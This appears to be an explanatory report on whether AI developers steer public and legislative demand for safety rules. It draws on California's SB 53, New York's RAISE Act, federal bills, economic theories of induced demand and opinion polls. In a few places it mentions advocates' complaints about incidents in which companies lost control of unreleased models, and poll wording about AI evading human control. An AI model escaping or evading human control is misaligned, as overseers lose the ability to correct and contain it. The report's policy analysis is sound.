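# How AI developers shape public and policymaker demand for AI safety measures

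## What does it mean to shape demand for AI safety, and who does the demanding?

Demand for AI safety measures means the measures that citizens, legislators and regulators want to require of AI companies. They express it in polls, votes, bills and rules. In this report, developers are companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of what the public and its representatives know about these models comes from the developers themselves, through interviews, advertising, research, testimony and lobbying. Developers shape demand when they use these channels to change what people ask for, and critics have long suspected them of doing so in their own interest.

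A voter may demand safe AI without having a view on how to achieve it, but a bill has to name something that a company must do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, mainly requires companies to publish a document. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must write a "frontier AI framework", post it on their websites and comply with it. The framework has to cover how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, but the company chooses its own approach to both.

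### From a wish to a clause

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for California legislators, describes the steps that led to SB 53. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener carried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group led by two academics and the head of a think tank. The group's report, published in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of its recommendations.

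Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and labor groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Legislators amended it "to address opposition concerns," in the committee's words. Among other changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Officials have also had a say since the bill became law. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers must file, and its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered.

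Voters who wanted AI made safe had no direct part in most of the decisions that shaped the law. Other people decided that it should address catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also decided that the remedy should be disclosure and that the penalty for each breach should be at most $1 million. Each decision was an opportunity to influence the law.

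### Who demands, and who tries to influence them

Citizens express demand through polls and elections, mostly in general terms, and surveys tend to find broad support for regulation. Legislators turn these general demands into legislative text and bargain over it. Regulators and other officials fill in what the text leaves open, and sometimes act without a new statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House task force, the SI Force, gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

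Developers try to influence all three groups, as do trade associations and investors. Trade associations such as TechNet lobby for many firms at once, and their positions don't necessarily match every member's. Investors have a financial stake in the outcome, and some fund super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

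Advocacy groups make different demands. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than by the companies, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further than Congress (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Businesses outside the technology industry also have a stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, health care and education among the established interests that AI threatens, any of which may want rules that protect it. Evidence that a developer tried to influence a bill therefore proves little, since other interested groups were trying to influence it too.

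### The measures in dispute

Most of the argument is about seven measures. Developers already carry out some of them without being legally required to, and have promised others. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Brockman and Elon Musk, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to run internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to read the results.

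| Measure | What it would make a developer do | Do leading developers do it by choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Publish its policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Yes, and they did so before any law required it |
| Testing before release | Check a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it | Yes, largely by methods they choose |
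| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when a model causes serious harm or escapes control | In part |
| Outside audits | Let an independent body check its safety work | Promised in the September 2026 accord |
| Licensing | Get government approval before releasing a model | No, since only a government can license |
| Legal liability | Pay for harm that its models do to others | No, since legislatures and courts impose it |
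| A pause | Stop or slow the development of more capable models | Not as a general practice |

California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and the bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes frameworks from Google DeepMind, Amazon, the Korean company NAVER and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Developers also usually publish test results in a "model card" when they release a model, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that these cards vary widely in detail. The coalition behind the ARI letter complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

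Congress has recently become more ambitious about the measures in the lower rows of the table. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills under discussion in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which they think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let a federal body limit how fast a company's models become more capable, which is closer to a pause than anything in the other two bills. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and contains no binding federal safety standards.

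State laws already passed are near the top of the table. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main reason to suspect companies of steering is that they were already doing what the law requires. But the overlap could also be innocent. According to the same finding in SB 53, not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and legislators who like an existing practice may simply want to make it uniform and compulsory.

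### How influence works on opinion

Few citizens will read a safety framework, so many will rely on elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or bodies that serve as a shortcut to an opinion. The White House meeting in September produced two differing cues. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the technology had "very real risks".

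A framing effect is a change in stated opinion caused by how someone describes an issue. For example, the same licensing bill can sound like a safety check or like red tape. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence on AI regulation and found that one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. Their count is evidence of which frames are in circulation, but it cannot show whether those frames changed anyone's mind. The researchers also did not set out to measure the extent of regulatory capture.

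Agenda-setting comes earlier than either. It is influence over which problems and solutions people discuss, and it can succeed without changing anyone's opinion on the questions being asked. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives an example. From late 2022, the debate about advanced models settled on "guardrails" against the riskiest uses, and commercial conduct within those guardrails got much less attention. Companies and advocacy groups both accepted that starting point and argued about which risks to address and which safeguards to use, so developers were not solely responsible for it.

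Self-regulation means limits that firms place on their own conduct without a legal requirement. The September accord, which Trump called "morally binding," is a clear example. Such limits may reduce support for a law by making it look unnecessary. Political scientists call this preemption, but American lawyers use that word for a national rule that overrides or blocks state laws. "Forestalling" is a better name for acting voluntarily first, and "federal preemption" can then refer only to the legal device. One example of federal preemption is the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported another in September, in a Senate draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. It is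 harder to say whether the accord forestalled anything. Its text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the voluntary steps into law over time.

### Informing, persuading, steering and capture

Policymakers need some of the information that developers give them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers, aware that they lack expertise, turn for it to large technology companies that have interests of their own. A company may inform, persuade or steer. Informing gives people facts so they can judge for themselves. Persuading tries to change what they want, in any direction. Steering moves demand toward measures the company already supplies or can supply cheaply.

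Suppose a developer tells a committee that very few firms are competent to audit an advanced model. If that is true, the developer has informed the committee. If it adds that an audit requirement would therefore be premature, it is persuading. If the committee then replaces the audit requirement with a duty to publish a document that the developer already publishes, the developer has steered. Every statement the developer made may have been accurate, so a lie is neither necessary nor sufficient to show steering.

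Steering is also different from regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. They sort that influence into 15 mechanisms. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* cites, uses the term more broadly for the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which would make nearly all successful lobbying capture. Wei and colleagues include harm in their definition because they regard some industry participation as inevitable and useful. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed at the start of 2024 did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

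A company could steer demand without capture by directing it toward a measure that is good for everyone. It might also achieve capture without changing anyone's demands, by getting a friendly official to quietly drop an enforcement case. Steering is easier to test for, because identifying capture requires deciding what the public interest is, and the experts in those interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

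### What would count as evidence

An episode counts as steering only if three conditions hold, and they are the test for every campaign, pledge and bill from here on:

1. Demand for safety measures changed.
2. Something a company did caused the change.
3. The change favours what that company already supplies or can supply cheaply.

Changes in demand are the easiest to observe because they show up in polls and successive drafts of a bill, but both can mislead. A legislator who drops audits from a bill to win votes may still want them as much as before. Similarly, a citizen's poll answer may shift with the wording of the question and not last a week.

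Most accusations are weakest on causation. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the version of the RAISE Act Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 required less of developers than the one the legislature had passed, and that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. But the new version also closely tracked California's law, and a governor might want two large states to have matching rules for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Separating these explanations requires either an experiment that shows a company's message to some people and not others, or documents that tie a particular request to a particular edit. The committee's list of cuts to SB 53 provides some of this evidence, but it attributes the cuts to the opposition as a whole without identifying who asked for what, and the one developer it names was a supporter.

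Whether a change favours the company depends on the timing. In 2025 legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 to placate its opponents. A year later OpenAI asked Congress to make independent assessment compulsory, along with testing, incident reporting and checks before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Audits may have become cheaper for the largest developers, or opposing them may have become politically harder. The relevant cost is what a measure would have cost the company when it took its position, compared with the other measures then under discussion.

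## How does public demand for AI safety differ from demand for an ordinary product?

Someone who wants a safer car can compare models and pay more for a better one, but someone who wants safer AI usually has to ask a government to impose a rule on companies, and may never find out whether the rule worked. Companies try to influence both kinds of demand, and these differences leave citizens with fewer defences than car buyers.

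### The car buyer and the citizen

Car buyers pay for safety largely to protect themselves and their families, though a crash can also injure pedestrians and other motorists. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people other than the customer. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, few of the victims would have chosen that model, and some might never have used AI.

A car buyer who spends a weekend reading crash-test results ends up with a safer car, but a citizen who spends it reading AI safety frameworks ends up with the same law as everyone else, because one vote or letter almost never decides the outcome. Economists call the choice not to learn about an issue for this reason "rational ignorance". *Democracy as a competitive discovery process*, by Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis, describes ignorance as frequently pervasive in both markets and democracies. But a car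 buyer who chooses badly personally suffers some of the consequences, and so has a reason to learn more before the next purchase.

Another difference is that a car buyer who wants side airbags has to give up something else to get them. A respondent who tells a pollster that outside auditors should inspect AI companies gives up nothing, and the pollster rarely mentions that audits might delay a product or raise its price. A poll can therefore show which way people lean without showing how much they would sacrifice. Opponents can raise these drawbacks later, as they do with the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which Birhane and colleagues often found in news coverage.

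Citizens are also asking for something AI developers may not want to provide. A carmaker profits from supplying airbags to people who will pay for them, but a licensing law or an audit requirement binds a company even if it objects. When meeting a demand costs a company money and brings in no revenue, it can be cheaper to change the demand. And since a law applies to everyone, a citizen who prefers a stricter one cannot get it from another supplier.

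These contrasts are matters of degree, because some of the American demand for safer cars went through politics, even though people buy cars for themselves. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a history of business power by the political scientist David Vogel, credits environmental and consumer activists with pushing Congress to adopt the Highway Safety Act.

### Why a quiet year proves little

The remaining problem for citizens, and the hardest to fix, is that AI safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after they have it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repair is a standard example. If a garage replaces a part and the car runs well afterwards, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty.

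Measures against rare disasters are an extreme kind of credence good, a good whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The probability of a year with no catastrophe is then 98% without the measure and 99% with it, so the public learns almost nothing from one such year about whether the measure works. For ten such years in a row, the probabilities are about 82% and 90%. It would take nearly 70 years with no catastrophe before that record became twice as likely under the working measure as under a useless one.

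Small failures happen more often than large ones and provide evidence faster, which is one argument for incident reporting. But they help only if they have the same causes as large failures. Otherwise the public has to judge a safety measure by its description or by the word of someone who understands it, who often works for a developer.

### What happens when the seller makes the diagnosis

Medicine is the best-studied case of this problem. A doctor diagnoses the illness, recommends the treatment and often earns a fee for providing it, and the patient can't easily check any of these steps. Health economists call the suspected result supplier-induced demand, or physician-induced demand when the supplier is a doctor. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson 2014), a review of the research, adopts economist Thomas McGuire's strict definition, under which a doctor induces demand by influencing what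 a patient wants in a direction the doctor believes is against the patient's interests. This definition excludes persuading a reluctant patient to have a necessary operation.

Early researchers compared places with many surgeons and places with few. Victor Fuchs estimated in 1978 that 10% more surgeons per head led to 3% more surgery, and Cromwell and Mitchell later put the increase in elective surgery at 1.3%. But surgeons may prefer to settle where people already want more operations. Dranove and Wehner applied a similar method to obstetricians and found that a larger supply of them increased the number of births. This implausible result showed how serious the problem was.

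Better evidence came from events that cut doctors' incomes without changing what patients needed. When American birth rates fell between 1970 and 1982, obstetricians responded by performing more Caesarean sections, which paid better than ordinary deliveries. Gruber and Owings estimated that obstetricians replaced about 10% of their income this way, an effect that Johnson calls modest. The effect was larger when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cut surgeons' fees in 1990. According to Winnie Yip, chest surgeons operated more, with the largest increases among those who lost the most income, and recovered on average 70% of what they had lost.

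Doctors can respond to money without inducing demand. Gruber and colleagues found that a 10% rise in what Medicaid, the programme for poorer Americans, paid for a Caesarean led to 8.4% more of them. Doctors might have put more effort into better-paid services even if their patients had understood everything. To isolate inducement, researchers need to compare well-informed patients with poorly informed ones.

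In China, Janet Currie and colleagues sent fake patients to doctors who had a financial reason to prescribe medicine. Some of the patients mentioned that they knew when the medicine was appropriate. Doctors prescribed it 25% more often to the others, although they could have taken the remark as a polite request not to prescribe. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied real births. Mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a Caesarean than comparable mothers who were not, and only a quarter of the gap arose because the two groups chose different providers. Financial incentives affected how obstetricians treated the other mothers but had little effect on how they treated fellow doctors, who also had better health outcomes.

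The more careful studies support a fairly definite conclusion that expert sellers shift demand toward what pays them, by amounts from small to substantial, and that they do it less to buyers who know the subject. Some older comparisons point the other way. In 1974 Bunker and Brown found that doctors' families had at least as much surgery as the families of lawyers, businessmen and ministers. Sellers who shift demand need not be dishonest. Texas Public Radio (2013) reported Johnson's view that the obstetricians were probably unaware that money influenced their decisions.

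### Where the medical comparison fails

AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models for dangerous abilities and then advise legislators on what to do about them. But most of the doctors in these studies earned more by treating more, whereas a developer usually has to pay for the safety measures it recommends. Developers are more like doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient and lose money on every extra hour of care. Johnson cites several studies in which such doctors spent less time with their patients and provided less care, though she warns that this alone doesn't prove inducement. If developers behave the same way, they will recommend too little safety, or the cheap kind. A measure that burdens a developer's rivals more than the developer could reverse the incentive.

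Fear of lawsuits may also distort which treatments doctors choose. Kessler and McClellan found that laws limiting malpractice claims reduced spending on heart patients without making their outcomes worse. They concluded that doctors had been providing care to protect themselves from lawsuits. A developer worried about liability might likewise prefer tests and documents that would look good in court, whether or not they prevented much harm.

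In other respects, the public is better placed than a patient, who typically listens to one doctor at a time. A legislative committee can hear from academics, advocacy groups and competing developers, which should limit any one company's influence, provided that the other witnesses know enough about the models. But outsiders often need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, so their assessments may still depend on information from that developer.

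The strict definition of induced demand also fits AI badly, because it requires experts to act against their own judgment. Steering, as defined earlier, does not require this. A company that sincerely considers published frameworks the best available measure can still steer legislators toward them. Something similar may happen in medicine. *Physician behavior and demand inducement*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, points out that doctors might induce demand even without a financial incentive.

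Researchers can find out whether a developer's message changed which safety measures people asked for, but they will find it much harder to tell whether people would have been safer with the measures they wanted before. Health economists can study how patients fared after thousands of births and operations, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes with and without audits.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

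Induced demand concerns an expert and a client, but the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a broader accusation against the whole consumer economy. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he disputed the usual defence of rising output, which is that people urgently want more goods. He argued that a want can be urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. In a rich society, production itself creates many wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively when producers advertise. Those wants therefore can't justify the production, which "only fills a void that it has itself created."

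Galbraith called this the dependence effect. He concluded only that economists could no longer assume that more output makes people in a rich society better off, not that it makes them worse off. His rhetoric went further than this, and to ridicule the usual view he imagined a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to fill them. AI is similar in one respect, since the companies that build the dangerous models are also the first to offer safeguards against them.

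He added a test for telling real wants from manufactured ones. Advertising works only on wants that are not very urgent, because a hungry man does not need to be told he needs food. This test works badly for safety. A person with high blood pressure may feel well and need a doctor to point out the danger, but the treatment is no less urgent. Most people likewise learn about catastrophic AI risk from someone else. The wish not to be harmed is surely their own, but a company might plausibly manufacture the belief that a particular document or test will protect them.

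Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, disputed the core of Galbraith's argument in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written any, he argued, but literature is still not worthless. He also denied that any one producer decides what consumers want. Each producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from one another and choose among all the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could determine what people want.

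His point about learned wants readily applies to AI. If citizens want safety frameworks because they heard about them from a developer, that is no reason to think the frameworks are useless. Critics who trace a demand back to a company still need to show that something better was available.

Hayek's point about competition applies less well to AI regulation. Consumers can ignore a company's advertisements and buy something else, but citizens all live under the same law. Developers who compete to sell chatbots also have no particular reason to compete by proposing strict regulation, and they may all prefer the same mild rules. Competing proposals have to come from advocacy groups, academics and dissenting companies. Whether Hayek's reassurance holds for AI therefore depends on how closely their influence matches that of the developers they oppose.

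### Lindblom's circle

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that the contest was badly uneven. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* is sympathetic and follows his argument closely. Governments lose elections when jobs and growth disappear, but in a market economy they can't order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements. Officials learn to consider what business needs before anyone asks. An official who gives business this privileged position, Lindblom wrote, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so."

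Lindblom's idea of circularity explains why voters may not push back. In principle, the public controls business through what it buys and how it votes. But if business has shaped the preferences behind those choices, the control is circular. *Charles E. Lindblom*, an encyclopedia article, quotes him as writing that "masses are persuaded to ask from elites only what elites wish to give them." He regarded this circularity as a possibility that needed serious investigation.

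In his account, business messages reach people mostly indirectly, through news stories, films, speeches and conversation, usually without a company's name attached. They confirm what people already take for granted, so they rarely have to change anyone's mind. The effect is strongest on fundamental matters such as private enterprise and the autonomy of companies, which people stop debating while lesser questions stay open. The equivalent in AI policy would be people debating how often a company should publish its test results without asking whether it should be free to build the model.

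Lindblom's main evidence was that voters in democracies asked for so little. They did not demand central planning or much greater equality, and on these matters they voted "very much like their elites." This is weak evidence, because voters who had considered central planning and disliked it would have behaved the same way. The book's reception illustrated the point more vividly. *The New York Review of Books* noted in 1978 that the oil company Mobil had paid for an advertisement in *The New York Times* attacking the book's argument. According to Blokland, Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to reply and learned that he would have to buy an advertisement too, which he could not afford.

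### The case that business often loses

The most direct reply to Lindblom is Vogel's *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987). Vogel argued that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on investment decisions and underestimated the ways politicians can influence them. He also argued that business is not the only group that needs inducements to do its job. He accepted that companies have considerable power but thought that ordinary interest-group politics could explain it. In *The new political science of corporate power*, published the same year, he wrote that this power rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy and the skill of particular companies.

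Other critics, including Cedric Sandford and Alan Wolfe, whose reviews Blokland discusses, objected that strong unions in Britain and elsewhere in Europe could check business in ways that Lindblom's American examples did not show. Blokland replies that British unions have since lost more than half their members. This supports Lindblom's account of Britain, but it also suggests that the balance of power can change a great deal within a generation.

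Business may also be too divided to shape opinion in one direction. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies the American power structure, summarizes a 2013 analysis by Mark Mizruchi, which found that corporate leaders became fragmented after their victories of the 1970s and 1980s and focused on their own companies. AI developers also disagree publicly over regulation. *American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000), an analysis of American lawmaking since the Second World War, found that even when business acts as a bloc, it loses legislative battles unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as taxes and pollution, also attract the most media attention, so voters notice them and politicians become more careful.

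Smith's finding that business needs public support to win weakens Lindblom's argument less than it first appears to. Needing that support gives companies a strong reason to cultivate it, and Smith concluded that they gain the most influence by working with think tanks and similar organizations to shape what Americans believe government should do. This is close to Lindblom's idea of circularity, except that in Smith's account companies have to work for public agreement and can fail to get it.

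Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that business groups have much more impact on American policy than groups with mass membership. In the summary from Northwestern University (2014), Gilens remarked that business groups often seek policies the public opposes. This supports Lindblom's idea that business has a privileged position, but if business had also fully shaped what the public wants, the public would not have opposed those policies. Companies may get the policies they want by persuading voters or regardless of what voters think, and a poll showing broad support for strict AI laws would be evidence only against the first.

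### What buyers can still do

Customers have some power over AI safety that does not depend on politics. They can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice or leaks their data. Business customers can do more, because they buy in bulk and employ people who understand the product. A hospital choosing software to write up patients' notes can try it on its own records, put error rates in the contract and refuse to renew. The hospital also has legal duties to its patients, so it must answer for some harms to people who never chose the software.

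A hospital that uses an AI model has little reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to attack a power grid. Suppose a developer has a million customers, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would prevent $20 million a year in expected harm. The safeguard is worth having overall, but if only 5% of the harm would fall on customers, it is worth an average of $1 a year to each of them and would add $5 a year to each bill. Customers who think only of themselves will choose a cheaper rival without it. Some people pay extra to help strangers, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do, but they would have to trust the developer that the safeguard works.

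A very large buyer might insist on protection for everyone. Lindblom hoped that governments could win control over companies by guaranteeing their profits, as the Pentagon seemed to do with arms manufacturers. In *Business and Bureaucracy*, McNaugher (1980) agreed that defence firms put up with close supervision. Many did so because they had nobody else to sell to. Firms with civilian customers could stop selling to the Pentagon, and some people worried that its paperwork had driven out some smaller suppliers, although falling military orders seemed to explain more of the loss. The leading AI developers sell to consumers and companies all over the world. A government can set conditions for the models it buys, but it will probably need a law to change how a developer treats everybody else.

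### What each theory predicts for AI

In all of these theories, companies can influence what people ask for. The theories differ on whom companies influence, how deeply, and when that influence fails. Later evidence can test them on those points.

| Theory | What we should find if it holds for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-induced demand | Developers' advice follows their own costs, and it moves people who know little about AI more than people who know a lot | Developers recommend measures that are expensive for them, or well-informed people move just as much |
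| Dependence effect | People start asking for a particular measure after developers begin to supply and promote it | The measure was already popular before any developer offered it |
| Circularity | People argue over details such as reporting rules but seldom ask for licensing or a pause, which would limit a company's freedom to build | Large and lasting majorities want those limits although developers oppose them |
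| Ordinary interest-group politics | Developers lose when the public is attentive and opposed to them, and do better on obscure details | Developers regularly win against an attentive and hostile public |

The prediction about timing is the easiest to misread, because a developer that expects a law may adopt the required measure early. Supply can then come before demand without causing it. The prediction about knowledge is harder to misread, because researchers can show the same company message to people chosen at random and compare those who understand the subject with those who do not.

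## What safety measures do citizens want, and can company leaders change their minds?

People in many countries tell pollsters that they want AI regulated and that safety should come before innovation. They are much less settled on who should write the rules, how strict the rules should be, and whom to believe about the risks. On these points, changing the question can change their answers considerably. Researchers have barely tested whether company leaders can also change them.

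### What people in seven countries chose

The broadest evidence is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries by two political scientists in Sweden (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, with country averages ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each respondent chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, would be developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally.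 These features were combined at random. Averaging over all the combinations shows how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. These figures understate the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time.

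The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. By the same calculation, respondents preferred rules developed by governments to rules developed by companies in about 53% of direct comparisons, a very slight preference. For AI in the workplace, they showed no clear preference. The preference for government rules was also three or four points stronger in later rounds than in the first, which suggests that people had hardly any view on the question when they first saw it.

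| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or company rules? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Company, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
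| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs were also about 8.5 points less in favor of putting safety first than people with none of these, and more in favor of government rules by a similar margin. Most legislators and senior officials belong to this group, so their own preferences may be a poor guide to how much safety voters want.

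### Does trusting the companies matter?

In their main analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's confidence in technology companies and their demand for regulation. If developers could reduce demand for regulation by winning people's confidence, those who trust them should want less of it. People with high confidence in the companies did favor government rules less than people with low confidence, but they still slightly preferred such rules.

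An earlier American study suggests the opposite. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 adults from May to July 2023. It measured trust in the industry with three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI development. Once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was, this link shrank to 0.14, and the link with support for banning the most advanced AI disappeared.

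The two findings can be reconciled. A person who agrees that AI "requires regulation" may have in mind a light rule that companies would accept, but such a rule wouldn't slow AI down. So trust in companies may have little to do with whether people want rules and more to do with how strict they want the rules to be. Trust may also have no effect of its own, because liking AI may lead people both to trust its makers and to oppose slowing it down.

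If the theory of supplier-induced demand holds for AI, the people who know least should be the easiest to influence. In the seven-country survey, respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred government rules more strongly than the rest, though both groups valued safety about equally. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that adults who knew less about what AI can do were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance on its development. Frequent users and people who called themselves experts were also more likely to do so, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in showing that informed people agree with it. Neither survey exposed respondents to a company's message, so the results show who might be easier to influence,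 but not whether companies have influenced them.

### Whom Americans would put in charge

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, 65% held this view and only 8% said the government had done too much. The 65% included majorities of Democrats, independents and, narrowly, Republicans (53%). Even among the few respondents who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% wanted the government to do more.

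They are less sure who should do the job. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a score of 6 or more and 48% gave a 10. But when the researchers asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above".

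Sargent and colleagues took that answer to mean that people had no opinion, though some may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among the other options, partnerships between governments and companies and partnerships between several countries got the most support. Private firms and the US government each got moderate support. People who considered monitoring more important were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

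The wording limits what anyone can conclude about oversight. Someone might reasonably trust OpenAI to manage and operate its own models while wanting a government agency to inspect them. The popularity of public-private partnerships is also ambiguous, since they would give companies a large role.

### How firm are these views?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. As the title suggests, the institute interprets the results as showing majority support for AI safety. The most revealing questions gave voters a choice between a ban and an alternative, with the same ban each time but a different alternative.

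| Choice offered to voters | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or set mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for the data-centre ban was 19 points lower when the alternative included safeguards, although the ban was worded identically in both questions. Voters could answer this way without changing their minds. A voter who likes data centres with safeguards best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would choose the ban only when the alternative lacked safeguards. On this reading, a ban is the first choice of 38% of voters, and another 19% would accept one if the only alternative were unregulated data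 centres.

A developer facing a hostile town meeting could therefore weaken the opposition by adding an option. This form of agenda-setting requires neither an argument nor a trusted speaker. But the safeguards in the poll were mandatory and generous, covering extreme risks, security, transparency and job protections such as worker retraining. The result doesn't show that a company could win over the same voters with a voluntary promise.

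The institute's wording also favoured the standards option. Its description mentioned preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. But the institute paired most options with the strongest objection to them, and it tried eight framings of federal oversight, which drew support ranging from 59% to 78%. So the public does seem to favour oversight, but a sponsor's choice of which question to publicise could change the headline figure by nearly 20 points.

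The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones, a far bigger gap than Lundgren and Tallberg measured in their seven-country experiment. Part of the difference comes from pooling the seven countries, some of which had no such preference. The institute also asked only who should lead, while people in the conjoint experiment had to weigh that against safety. Americans may well prefer government rules when asked directly and still care much more about what the rules are for. That would leave companies some room to argue that they should write the rules, provided the rules look protective.

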